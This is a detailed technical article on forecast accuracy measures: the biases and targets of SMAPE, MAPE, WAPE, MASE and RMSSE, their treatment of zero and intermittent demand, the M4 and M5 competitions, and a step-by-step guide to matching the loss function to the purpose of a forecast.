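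| Forecast | MAPE | SMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 150 | 50% | 40% |
| 200 | 100% | 66.7% |

The gap is small for forecasts within 10 per cent of the actual value and very wide for bad ones. Goodwin and Lawton also found that SMAPE can fall as the absolute error rises. Here, a forecast of 190 misses by 90 and has a SMAPE of 62 per cent, which is lower than the SMAPE for the forecast of 50, which misses by 50.

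Tabataba (2017), in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, concluded that SMAPE is biased towards large forecasts even though its range is the same for overestimates and underestimates. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) calls it arguably less symmetric than MAPE. By contrast, the survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) says that overestimates and underestimates of the same magnitude contribute equally. This is true if "magnitude" means a ratio, such as double and half, but not if it means a number of units.

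In *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017) read Armstrong more charitably, as wanting the same worst case for low and high forecasts. MAPE limits only the error of low forecasts, whereas SMAPE is 2 for a forecast of zero and approaches 2 as the forecast grows without limit. Hyndman finds the dispute unhelpful because whether symmetry matters, and on which scale, depends on the problem.

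### The target

For positive forecasts and outcomes, SMAPE can be rewritten as

L(x, y) = 2·tanh(|ln x − ln y| / 2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to its argument near zero and levels off at 1. To check this, divide the top and bottom of the original formula by y and write the ratio x/y as e raised to the power ln x − ln y. The loss therefore depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. For small errors it is nearly |ln x − ln y|, the absolute error of the logarithms, whose best forecast is the median. For large errors it flattens out.

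*How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, by Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, derives SMAPE and similar measures theoretically. These measures resemble one another because a loss that ignores units can depend only on the ratio x/y, and if it also stays the same when x and y are swapped, it can depend only on |ln x − ln y|. SMAPE also has an upper limit.

If demand is lognormal, Granger's result for symmetric distributions applies on the log scale, so the best forecast is the median. In the earlier example with σ = 0.8, the median is about 27 per cent below the mean, and the expected loss is 58 per cent.

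SMAPE doesn't always point low, however. If demand is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, the best forecast is about 55.6, while the mean and the median are both 50. The shop is similar:

| Forecast | Expected SMAPE |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.8% |
| 3 | 47.5% |
| 3.5 | 47.1% |
| 4 | 46.2% |
| 5 | 51.6% |

Every forecast from 3 to 4 has the same mean absolute error, but of these, 4 has the lowest SMAPE. A company that tunes all its forecasts to minimize SMAPE could therefore forecast above the mean for one product and well below it for another, depending on the shape of each product's demand distribution.

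*Are you sure you're precise?* (R-bloggers, 2019) says "we don't know" which statistic minimizes expected SMAPE or MAPE in general. Gneiting had already identified the MAPE statistic as a weighted median. The SMAPE statistic is harder to identify because the weights depend on the forecast, and Gneiting notes that such losses need to be worked out case by case.

The slope of the expected loss gives a condition that the best forecast must satisfy. Raising the forecast x increases the loss at a rate of 4y/(x + y)² if the outcome y is below x, and decreases it at that rate if y is above x. The best forecast is therefore a median of the distribution after reweighting by y/(x + y)². This weight is largest for outcomes equal to the forecast and shrinks as the ratio between them moves away from 1. Because the weights depend on the forecast itself, forecasters usually find the best value by trying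 candidates numerically.

More than one value can satisfy the condition. Suppose a product sells 2 units with probability 0.55 and, when a wholesaler calls, 20 units with probability 0.45. The expected SMAPE is 74 per cent at a forecast of 2 and 90 per cent at a forecast of 20, but it peaks at 105 per cent near 7.7. A program that starts at 10 and only moves to forecasts with lower expected SMAPE will stop at 20 and miss the better forecast of 2. Expected absolute error doesn't have this problem, because it falls steadily as the forecast moves from 20 to 2.

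The same example illustrates Kolassa's (2026) finding, in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, that SMAPE always rewards whole-number forecasts for count data. The rewritten formula shows why. Plotted against ln x, the loss for each outcome is concave on either side of that outcome. The expected loss is therefore concave between neighbouring possible outcomes, and its lowest point there is at one end, so the best forecast is always a value that demand can take. This is coarse for a slow-selling product. If demand is Poisson, the best forecast is 1 whether the mean is 0.8 or 1.2. Absolute error has much the same limitation, because the median of a count is nearly always a whole number.

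### Zero outcomes

SMAPE is often recommended for series with zeros because it stays finite when the outcome is zero. But when y = 0, every positive forecast x gets the same score, 2x/x = 2. If the shop sells nothing, forecasts of 0.1 and 500 both score 200 per cent.

The loss is also exactly 2 whenever the forecast and the outcome have opposite signs, because |x − y| then equals |x| + |y|. *Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* (2025) uses SMAPE rather than MAPE for forecasts of changes in employment, which often hover around zero, because SMAPE is bounded and gave more interpretable results. The bound prevents absurd scores, but it also means that forecasting a rise of 10 jobs before a fall of 10 gets the same loss as forecasting a rise of 10,000 before a fall of 10,000.

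When the forecast and the outcome are both zero, the formula gives 0/0. *Time to Revist Exact Match* counts this as no error, which seems sensible for a perfect forecast. Other analysts leave such cases out. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, recommends stating a convention explicitly and reporting undefined cases instead of silently substituting a constant.

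The convention for 0/0 can reverse a ranking. Suppose the shop has no customers on 55 per cent of days and its usual demand on the others. If 0/0 counts as zero, always forecasting zero has an expected SMAPE of 90 per cent, against 131 per cent for always forecasting 4. If the analyst drops the 0/0 days instead, the zero forecast scores 200 per cent, the maximum, while the forecast of 4 still scores 131 per cent.

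With 0/0 counted as zero, it is possible to work out when zero is the best forecast. Let p be the share of days with no demand, and let m be the lowest expected SMAPE on the other days. Always forecasting zero costs nothing on the p days and 2 on the rest, for a total of 2(1 − p). The best positive forecast costs 2p + (1 − p)m. Zero is better when

2(1 − p) < 2p + (1 − p)m, that is, when p > (2 − m)/(4 − m).

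For the shop, m = 0.462, so zero becomes the best forecast under SMAPE when more than about 43 per cent of days have no demand, compared with 50 per cent under absolute error. More erratic demand on the selling days raises m and so lowers the SMAPE threshold. For lognormal demand with σ = 0.8, the threshold is about 41 per cent.

Below the threshold, the best forecast depends only on the selling days, because zeros add the same 2p to the expected loss of every positive forecast. The table shows the shop's forecast as quiet days become more common.

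| Share of days with no demand | Mean | Median | Best forecast under SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.15 | 3 | 4 |
| 30% | 2.45 | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 2.10 | 1 to 2 | 4 |
| 45% | 1.93 | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |

At 40 per cent the forecast is nearly twice the mean, and at 45 per cent it is zero. For a Poisson product, the forecast switches from zero to one at a mean of about 0.76, slightly above the 0.69 at which the median does. A chain with 100 products that each sell 0.7 units a day on average would forecast total daily sales of 0 instead of 70. If each sold 0.8 units, it would forecast 100 instead of 80.

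When many of the actual values are zero, rounding can affect SMAPE more than forecasting skill does. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a set of benchmarks for epidemic forecasts, uses SMAPE on case counts with many zeros, alongside MAE, RMSE and a scaled error. In a week with no cases, a forecast of 0.01 cases has an error of 200 per cent, while a forecast of exactly 0 has an error of zero. A neural network's output is rarely exactly zero, so rounding it could greatly improve SMAPE without predicting the course of the disease any better. Reporting the other measures as well helps guard against this.

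### Unnecessary, dangerous, or usefully bounded

Kolassa's paper collects these shortcomings and concludes that SMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that forecasters should not use it. Kolassa and Roland Martin had already compared several percentage errors in 2011, using die rolls to simulate demand, which gives the same distribution as the shop's. SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011) reports their finding that each version, including the symmetric one, can encourage a biased forecast.

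Calling SMAPE "unnecessary" is fair when a series stays far above zero and the errors are small. A 10 per cent error under MAPE is then 9.5 or 10.5 per cent under SMAPE, and anyone who wants a percentage could use MAPE, whose target is at least known. Calling it "dangerous" is fair for intermittent series, which are often the reason people adopt SMAPE.

The best argument for SMAPE is its upper limit. In the earlier example, where one bad day in a hundred raised MAPE to 59 per cent, SMAPE is only about 12 per cent. Chen and colleagues value this resistance to outliers, though they criticise the asymmetry. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, finds no measure superior to all others but prefers SMAPE and mean squared error for reporting the results of a forecasting method.

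A bound is also convenient when forecasts can fail completely. NeuroBench's *sMAPE* documents the score for a task in which models predict a chaotic function. Predictions there can diverge to infinity, and under squared error one such failure would make the average infinite. With SMAPE it scores at most 200, so the benchmark can still average over several series. In *Time to Revist Exact Match*, an answer that can't be read as a number gets the maximum error.

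But these are reasons to bound the loss, and SMAPE is only one way to do that. The table compares it with three alternatives for the shop. Kolassa and Martin examined the middle two, and Kim and Kim proposed the last in 2016.

| Loss | Upper limit | Shop's best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SMAPE, 2∣x − y∣/(x + y) | 2 | 4 |
| Error divided by the larger of x and y | 1 | 4 |
| Percentage error, cut off at 100 per cent | 1 | 3 |
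| Arctangent of the percentage error | 1.57 | 3 |

All four reach their upper limit for any positive forecast when the outcome is zero, so on a day without sales a near miss scores no better than a large one. Chen and colleagues avoid this by changing the denominator to the sum of the forecaster's absolute error and that of a benchmark method. Equal misses above and below the outcome then get the same loss, and on a day without sales a small miss gets a lower loss than a large one.

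A bounded loss is riskier for training than for evaluation. If demand is 1, the slope of SMAPE is 0.44 at a forecast of 2 and only 0.0004 at a forecast of 100, so a training step would hardly move the worse forecast. Under absolute error the slope is 1 in both cases.

### Changing the denominator for sparse series

Several authors have kept SMAPE but changed its denominator. Chen and Yang proposed a version with an extra term. According to Chen and colleagues, this version stops zero outcomes from inflating the score but leaves the asymmetry in place. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) modified the denominator with a constant of 0.1 because values close to zero in both its datasets made the ordinary SMAPE unstable.

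The journal *Foresight* published three short articles on the subject in 2025. Hyndman (2025), in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, retold the history of the asymmetry. Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposed a new version for non-negative forecasts and outcomes, designed to cope with both large values and sparse series. Smyl abbreviated it msMAPE, which is also the name of Chen and Yang's modified version, so readers again need to check which formula an author means. Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, commented on Smyl's proposal and called for simulations to find out how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations.

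Testing the simplest repair on the shop shows why that is good advice. The repair adds 1 to the denominator, which makes the loss 2|x − y|/(x + y + 1). This is the same as adding half a unit to both the forecast and the outcome before applying ordinary SMAPE. On a day without sales, a forecast of 0.1 now has a loss of 0.18 and a forecast of 4 has a loss of 1.6, so the size of the error matters again, and 0/0 no longer occurs. With no demand on 10, 30 and 40 per cent of days, the best forecasts are 3, 3 and 2, much closer to the mean and the median than the 4 that ordinary SMAPE gives in all three cases. At 45 per cent the best forecast still drops to zero.

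The constant also makes the loss depend on the scale of measurement, which percentage errors were meant to avoid. If the shop counts in boxes of six and keeps adding 1, the constant is worth six units instead of one. With no demand on 40 per cent of days, the best forecast is then one sixth of a box, or 1 unit, compared with 2 units when the shop counts in single units.

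## Comparing accuracy across series of different size

Companies favor MAPE and SMAPE partly because percentages can be averaged over products that sell in very different volumes. But both measures change what the forecast estimates. Minimizing MAPE estimates a median weighted towards small outcomes, and minimizing SMAPE estimates a statistic with no simple description. Other measures remove the units and change the estimate less, because they divide by a total, a typical past error or another method's error instead of by each outcome.

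### When the largest series dominates

Suppose a company sells about 10 units a day of one product and about 10,000 of another. Method A misses by 5 units every day on the small product and by 500 on the large one, while method B misses by 1 and 520. B's error is a fifth of A's on the small product and only 4 per cent larger on the large one, yet A has both the lower average MAE (252.5 against 260.5) and the lower average MSE (about 125,000 against 135,200). A would still have the lower average MSE if it missed the small product by 140 units a day, fourteen times that product's daily sales.

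The M-competition of 1982 compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Zellner later called a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recounts that Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) likewise traced good MSE results in the competition to a small number of series.

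Armstrong and Collopy also tested whether a ranking of methods from one group of series holds for another. They divided 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition into five groups each and ranked 11 to 13 methods in every group. The average correlation between the groups' rankings was 0.20 under RMSE and 0.50 under MAPE. For one-year-ahead forecasts, they estimated that RMSE would need 170 series to match the reliability of their most reliable measure with 18.

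Users sometimes want the large series to dominate. A's errors total 505 units a day and B's 521, so if an error of one unit matters equally in every series, A is the better method for this company. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* accepts this reasoning for series whose scales are meaningful, such as retail sales. The reasoning fails when the units aren't comparable, as with kilograms of nails and pallets of bricks, or when the aim is to find a method that will also work on other series.

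### Dividing by total demand

The weighted absolute percentage error, or WAPE, is

WAPE = Σ|x − y| / Σ|y|.

WAPE, the version of MAPE weighted by sales volume that many companies use, equals MAE divided by the average outcome. On any one test set the denominator is the same for every method, so WAPE ranks methods exactly as MAE does. Over a long test set, the median is the forecast that minimises it. In the example, A still has the lower error, at 5.0 per cent against 5.2.

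WAPE therefore turns MAE into a percentage without the distortions of MAPE, but it keeps the weaknesses of MAE. For the product whose demand is Poisson with mean 0.4, always forecasting zero gives a long-run WAPE of 100 per cent, and forecasting the mean gives 134 per cent.

Calculating a WAPE for each series and averaging the results gives each product equal weight. This reverses the ranking, with 27.5 per cent for A and 7.6 per cent for B. *Phorecaster365* recommends reporting both this average and the pooled WAPE, since the average describes a typical series and the pooled WAPE describes total error relative to volume.

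Averaging separate WAPEs has a further problem when the test window is short. The denominator contains the outcomes being forecast, so windows with low demand count for more. If the window is a single day, a series' WAPE is its absolute percentage error, and the shop's best forecast is 2, as under MAPE. With two days, it rises to 3, which is one of the medians. A slow product may also sell nothing during the window, which leaves its WAPE undefined. For the Poisson product with mean 0.4, this happens in about 6 per cent of weeks.

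### Dividing by past errors

Hyndman and Koehler proposed a different divisor in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, so its average absolute error on the training data is the average size of the change from one period to the next. For a training series of n values,

Q = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ|yₜ − yₜ₋₁|.

A scaled error is an error divided by Q, and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average of |x − y|/Q. A MASE below 1 means the forecasts had a smaller average absolute error than the naive method had on the training data.

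The shop's demand changes by 1.94 units on average from one day to the next. Any forecast from 3 to 4 therefore has an expected MASE of 1.5/1.94 = 0.77, and a forecast of 2 has 0.94. The best forecasts are the medians, as under MAE.

The target survives because Q is known before the outcome. For any loss L and any fixed divisor c,

E[L(x, Y)/c] = E[L(x, Y)]/c,

and the two sides are lowest at the same x. If the divisor is the outcome itself, as in MAPE, it can't be taken outside the average, so the target changes.

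Dividing each series' errors by a fixed number Q doesn't change the best forecast for any single product, but it does change how much each product counts in comparisons across series. A one-unit error counts as 1/Q, so it counts for more on a steady product, where Q is smaller, than on an erratic one. This affects which method scores best overall and how a model with shared parameters trades off accuracy between products.

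The same idea works with squares. The root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE, of one series over h test periods is

RMSSE = √[ (1/h) · Σ(x − y)² / ( (1/(n − 1)) · Σ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² ) ].

For the shop, the average squared change from day to day is 5.83, twice the variance. Forecasting the mean has an expected squared error equal to the variance, so its RMSSE over a long test is √0.5, or about 0.71.

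In a 2006 article in *Foresight*, Hyndman tested several forecasting methods on monthly sales of a lubricant. Sales were zero in many months, so MAPE was infinite. MASE was finite, and he could still use it to compare the methods.

Scaled errors are harder to explain to managers than percentages. The usual divisor is the error of a forecast one period ahead, so a forecast four weeks ahead can be good even if its MASE is well above 1. For seasonal series, the divisor should come from a seasonal benchmark. *Phorecaster365* uses the change from the same day a week earlier as the divisor in its weekly variant.

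### Square roots and flat histories

RMSSE takes the square root for each series before averaging across series. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) note in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* that RMSE equals MAE for a single data point, so with one forecast per series the target of RMSSE is the median.

With more forecasts per series, the target moves from the median towards the mean. The table shows the constant forecast with the lowest expected RMSSE for a product that sells one unit on one day in five and nothing on the others, so its mean daily sales are 0.2 and its median is 0.

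| Days in the test window | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.12 |
| 28 | 0.19 |

A retailer who tests on one week at a time would favour forecasts about 40 per cent too low for this product, despite choosing squared errors to estimate the mean. The shortfall is a larger share of the mean for products that sell even less often. Averaging the squared scaled errors over all series and taking a single square root at the end avoids the problem.

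Scaled errors can also become very large when the history is nearly constant. Suppose a product sold 10 units on 99 of its 100 training days and 11 on one day in the middle. Only two of the 99 daily changes differ from zero, so Q is 2/99, or about 0.02. If demand then rises to 15 while the forecast stays at 10, the scaled error is about 250. If 99 other products have an average MASE of 0.7, adding this one raises the average to about 3.2. If the history is exactly constant, Q is zero and the scaled error is undefined or infinite.

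Scaled errors also have a small divisor when a series has very few sales, because most of its daily changes are zero. An analyst should check the smallest divisors before trusting an average of scaled errors.

### Averaging ratios

A third approach divides a method's MAE on the test data by the MAE of a benchmark on the same data. This is the relative MAE. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, restate a proposal they made in 2013 for combining these ratios across series. If series i has nᵢ forecasts and a relative MAE of rᵢ, then

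AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ nᵢ·ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ ),

which is a weighted geometric mean.

Davydenko and Fildes use an example to argue against the ordinary average of error ratios. A method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, so the ratios are 1/2 and 2. They average 1.25, which suggests that the benchmark is better. If the two methods swap roles, the average is still 1.25, so the method that looked worse now looks better. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Davydenko and Fildes conclude that MASE is biased in favour of the benchmark.

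The reversal is real, but "bias" is a debatable name for it, because the ordinary average is a correct weighted average of the losses under each benchmark, and changing the benchmark changes the weights. The geometric mean removes the dependence on the benchmark, but it is not an average loss. It treats a reduction in error from 40 to 20 as equal to a reduction from 10 to 5, and Armstrong and Collopy warn that relative measures of this kind are a poor guide to economic benefit. A perfect forecast for one series also makes the whole measure zero.

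The target is the median if each series has many forecasts, because each series' MAE is then close to its expected value, and taking the logarithm doesn't change which forecast minimizes it. Davydenko and Fildes acknowledge that short series can distort the measure, but consider the effect usually negligible with more than five forecasts per series.

They tried the measure on 412 series from a manufacturer of consumer goods, where experts had adjusted the forecasts from a computer system. The adjustments raised MAPE from 47.9 to 56.9 per cent, which suggests that they made the forecasts worse and might have led a company that relied on MAPE to end them. But MASE fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and the geometric measure showed an average improvement of 10 per cent. The results differed most for upward adjustments, which raised MAPE from 38.9 to 61.5 per cent, while MASE stayed at 0.97 and the geometric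 measure showed a 4 per cent improvement.

The next table shows methods A and B again, for a hypothetical case where the naive forecast misses by 2 units on the small product and by 1,000 on the large one, in both training and test data.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Target for each series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average MSE | 125,012.5 | 135,200.5 | mean |
| Average MAE | 252.5 | 260.5 | median |
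| WAPE over both products | 5.0% | 5.2% | median |
| Average of two WAPEs | 27.5% | 7.6% | median, if the window is long |
| Average MASE | 1.50 | 0.51 | median |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.12 | 0.51 | median, if the window is long |

### The M5 competition's measure

The M5 competition of 2020 was the largest public test of scaled squared errors. Entrants forecast daily unit sales at Walmart 28 days ahead for 42,840 series, ranging from one product in one store to the total across ten stores. The previous competition, M4, used SMAPE and a variant of MASE.

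*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) explains why the competition changed to RMSSE. Many of the series are mostly zeros, so absolute errors would have given better scores to forecasts close to zero. The organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, which squared errors reward. They also calculated each divisor only from the period after a product's first sale, because many products went on sale partway through the data.

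The M5 competition's organizers combined the scaled errors of all the series in a weighted average, the WRMSSE. Each series' weight depended on its sales in dollars over the last 28 training days. The 12 levels of aggregation, from single products in single stores up to the company total, had equal weight. The one series for total sales therefore counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

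Hewamalage and colleagues tested how reliable the resulting rankings were. They split the product-store series into random halves 76 times, ranked the submitted methods on each half, and correlated the two rankings. For the top five methods, the correlation was 0.29 under the competition's measure, 0.60 under MAE weighted by dollar sales, and 0.83 under WAPE without those weights. They also compared the first and last 14 days of the test period. The correlation was −0.14 for the top 50 methods, so a good result in the first 14 days was not a useful guide to the last 14.

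Weighting by dollar sales restores the scale differences that RMSSE removed, so a few large series dominate again. When Hewamalage and colleagues pooled all 42,840 series with equal weights, the correlations between halves were close to 1, but the aggregate series had almost no influence, even though a retailer has good reasons to care about total sales. The low correlations under sales weights are a reason not to read much into the order of the top five. Hewamalage and colleagues still expect the broad findings, such as the success of decision-tree models, to hold.

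As they note, stability alone doesn't make a measure good. Ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. SMAPE was among the most stable measures, but when they searched for the constant multiplier that gave each method's product-store forecasts the lowest SMAPE, it was zero for every method.

The competition's measure suited its goal of forecasting average sales well. It takes the square root separately for each series, which pulls the target slightly below the mean, but with 28 test days the effect is small for all but the slowest-selling products.

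### Why slow products have larger percentage errors

Even a perfect forecast has a larger percentage error on a product that sells slowly. If demand is Poisson, its variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of average sales. A product that sells 100 times as much has errors about 10 times as large in units and about a tenth as large in per cent.

The table gives the lowest long-run errors that any forecaster can achieve when demand is Poisson with a constant, known mean.

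| Average daily sales | Lowest MAE | Lowest WAPE | Lowest MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8.0% | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 79.8 | 0.8% | 0.71 |

A company-wide goal of 20 per cent is therefore impossible for the product that sells 10 units a day. For the product that sells 10,000, a forecaster could meet the goal with errors 25 times as large as they need to be.

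Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) call the resulting mistake the "naïve scaling trap" in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*. They demonstrate it on M5 data with an artificial forecast, constructed from the actual sales so that those sales look like random draws from the predicted Poisson distributions. The forecast is therefore equally good in every department. In one food department, where a product sells 2.45 units a day on average, it had a WAPE of 37 per cent and an MAE of 0.90. In one hobby department, where the average is 0.32, the WAPE was 77 per cent and the MAE 0.24. A manager who looked at WAPE would send data scientists to the hobby department, and one who looked at MAE would send them to the food department, although neither department needs them.

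Tichy and colleagues recommend grouping the forecasts by predicted sales rate and comparing the error in each group with the error a Poisson forecast would have there. The groups must be based on the forecast, not the outcome, because days selected for their high sales will nearly always look underforecast.

The Poisson benchmark suits groceries better than products that customers buy in large batches, such as bathroom tiles. At Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, about 87.5 per cent of items sell one at a time. Real forecasts usually do worse than the benchmark because nobody knows the true sales rate exactly. Limited stock can make forecasts appear to beat it, since recorded sales then vary less than demand.

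Tichy and colleagues include MASE among the measures that depend on the sales rate. The table suggests a partial exception when average demand is constant, because the naive forecast's errors then grow with sales at almost the same rate as the unavoidable errors. MASE does depend on the sales rate when demand also follows a predictable pattern, such as busy Saturdays. The naive forecast misses this pattern, which grows in proportion to sales, while the noise grows only with the square root of sales. A perfect forecast therefore has a lower MASE on fast-selling products than on slow ones. Computing the divisor from changes since the same day a week earlier removes most of a weekly pattern from it.

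### Average scores against average ranks

Analysts can avoid choosing a divisor by ranking the methods on each series and averaging the ranks. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* calls this a more robust way to compare methods across scales, but notes that a method could win by being slightly better on every series but one and much worse on that one. A similar measure, the share of forecasts that beat a benchmark, was the most consistent in Armstrong and Collopy's study, with an average correlation of 0.70 between groups.

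Comparing forecasts by average rank can change the target, even when the ranks are based on the right loss. For example, we can rank forecasts of 0.4 and 0 by squared error for the earlier Poisson product with mean 0.4. On a one-day test, the zero forecast has the better average rank because it wins whenever nothing sells, which is 67 per cent of the time. On a 28-day test, the forecast of 0.4 wins about 97 per cent of the time. The average squared error favours 0.4 at both lengths.

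*Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect for forecasts of quantiles and whole distributions. With two models, the one with the lower score on more than half of the series gets the better average rank. Comparing average ranks therefore estimates the sign of the median difference in score, but the sign of the mean difference determines which model has the lower expected loss. The median and mean can have opposite signs when the differences are skewed. Pinball losses at high quantile levels are very skewed, because outcomes above the forecast are rare but produce large losses.

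In their simulation, outcomes followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. One model was exactly right and the other assumed a standard deviation of 0.85, so its upper quantiles were too low. They drew 100,000 test sets at each of three lengths and compared the models' pinball losses at the 0.99 level. The wrong model had the lower loss in 91 per cent of test sets with 4 outcomes, 58 per cent with 28 and 37 per cent with 100. The right model had the lower average loss at all three lengths. Ranking the models on each test set therefore favoured the wrong one at the two shorter lengths, and adding more series doesn't correct this, though using longer test sets does.

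Ranking models by the median score or by the geometric mean of relative scores also put the wrong model first on the shortest test sets. This is evidence against using AvgRelMAE when each series has only a few forecasts, although the simulation tested quantile and distribution scores, not MAE.

Corani and colleagues then used the M5's product-store series to compare two models of slow-moving demand, the Poisson distribution and the negative binomial, which allows more variation and so more sudden spikes. At the 0.995 quantile level, the Poisson had the better average rank at every test length up to the full 28 days, while the negative binomial always had the better average scaled score. At the 0.975 level, the Poisson had the better average rank on short tests and the negative binomial on longer ones. Nobody knows the true distribution of real sales, so this evidence is weaker than the simulation.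 But the switch at 0.975 is what the simulation would lead us to expect if the negative binomial were better, and earlier research on intermittent demand also favours it.

The usual objection to average scaled scores is that the result might depend on the divisor. Corani and colleagues tried three divisors: the naive method's MAE, the average of the training data, and the training score of a forecast that uses the past frequencies of each sales figure. On the M5 data and two smaller collections, all three led to the same choice of model at each quantile level. Corani and colleagues still advise checking at least two divisors, particularly because the naive MAE may give too much influence to the series with the most zeros.

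Comparing average scores leaves open how to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter. With thousands of series, even tiny differences tend to be statistically significant under the standard test.

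## Matching the loss to the purpose and the evaluation

Gneiting simulated a volatile asset over 100,000 days and scored three forecasters with four losses. One reported the true mean each day, one always forecast 0.05, and one always forecast 5. The forecaster who reported the true mean scored best under only one of the four losses, and had a higher absolute error than the one who always forecast 0.05.

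| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best forecast for each loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The last two columns are multiples, so 1.00 means 100 per cent.

The values are so skewed that a forecast of the mean is too high on 68 per cent of days. Its absolute error is only about 3 per cent lower than that of forecasting zero every day, and forecasting 0.05 gives a slightly lower error than either.

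Percentage error has an infinite expected value here, so a few days with outcomes almost at zero determine the average. On such a day the error is roughly the forecast divided by the outcome, so it grows in proportion to the forecast. The forecaster who always gives 5 therefore has an average error a hundred times that of the one who always gives 0.05.

Relative error can exceed 100 per cent only when the forecast is too low. For the informed forecaster, this happens when the outcome is more than twice her forecast, which it is on 16 per cent of days. For the constant forecast of 5, the outcome would have to exceed 10.

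The last row of the table gives the informed forecaster's scores if she learns the loss beforehand and reports the best forecast for it. Under percentage error, that forecast is a number just above zero. She then does at least as well as both constant forecasters under every loss, although she has no new information about the asset.

### Announce the loss or name the statistic

Either of Gneiting's two arrangements would fix the contest. If the organiser announces in advance that forecasts will be scored by absolute error, the informed forecaster will report the median and win. If the organiser asks for the mean and scores the answers by squared error, she will win with her original forecasts.

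The M4 competition of 2018 is a harder case because the organisers scored each forecast by both SMAPE and MASE. Entrants submitted one point forecast per period for each of 100,000 series. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) put the correlation between the two measures at about 0.90, but note that they can rank methods differently, which is why the organisers combined them. The organisers divided each entry's SMAPE and MASE by those of a simple benchmark and averaged the two ratios.

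In *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the competition, Kolassa (2020) objected that different measures call for different forecasts. On this view, an entrant should submit one forecast for each measure. The shop illustrates the problem if it has no customers on 30 per cent of days and its usual demand on the others.

| Forecast | MAE | SMAPE |
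|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.88 | 102% |
| 3 | 1.95 | 93% |
| 4 | 2.25 | 92% |

The best forecast is 2 under MAE, and therefore under MASE, but 4 under SMAPE. An entrant who had to give one number would do well to choose 3, whose score is within 4 per cent of the best under both MAE and SMAPE.

M4 did formally meet Gneiting's condition, because entrants knew the combined measure in advance and it is a valid loss. The benchmark's scores don't depend on the entry, so the measure is a weighted sum of SMAPE and MASE. The forecast that minimizes this sum is generally not a named statistic such as the mean or median, which makes the winning forecasts hard to interpret outside the competition. This mattered less for M4 than it would for sparse retail data, because most M4 series stay well above zero, and if demand is lognormal the best forecast under both SMAPE and MASE is the median.

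A plainer mismatch, common in papers on time-series models, is to score a median forecast by MSE. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) adapted a small language model to forecasting. They trained it with the pinball loss at nine quantile levels, then used the median as the forecast for every point measure, including MSE. If demand is lognormal with a median of 100 and σ = 0.8, the mean is 138, so a model that predicted the median perfectly would have an MSE 8 per cent above the minimum, while one that overestimated the median by 38 per cent would reach the minimum. Roger and colleagues could easily have avoided this, because their model gives a probability for each of 1,024 ranges of values, from which they could have computed the mean.

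Their results also show how much the best model can depend on the measure. For forecasts one step ahead, Chronos-2 had the lowest MSE and MAE, the classical method ARIMA had the lowest MASE, and an earlier Chronos model had the lowest MAPE and SMAPE. For forecasts 64 steps ahead, MAPE was in the millions for most models, because some outcomes were at or near zero and the formula added only 10⁻⁸ to the denominator. The lowest MAPE of all thirteen entries, about 55,000, came from a network trained from random weights for 128 steps, whose forecasts had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcomes.

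### Choosing a loss step by step

The choice of loss starts from the use of the forecast and works towards the formula:

1. Write down what the forecast feeds, such as an order, a budget total or a promise to a customer.
2. Name the statistic that this use needs, for the period and the level of detail at which someone will act on it.
3. Choose a strictly consistent loss for that statistic. Use it to rank the forecasts and, where the software allows, to train the model.
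4. If the evaluation pools several series, divide each series' loss by a scale computed from past data and decide how much each series should count.
5. Compare the average losses on outcomes the models have not seen, and test whether the difference could be chance.

Matching the loss during training can be difficult because many statistical models come with their own fitting method, such as maximum likelihood. R-bloggers advises choosing the evaluation measure based on the statistic the forecast should estimate, regardless of how the models were fitted.

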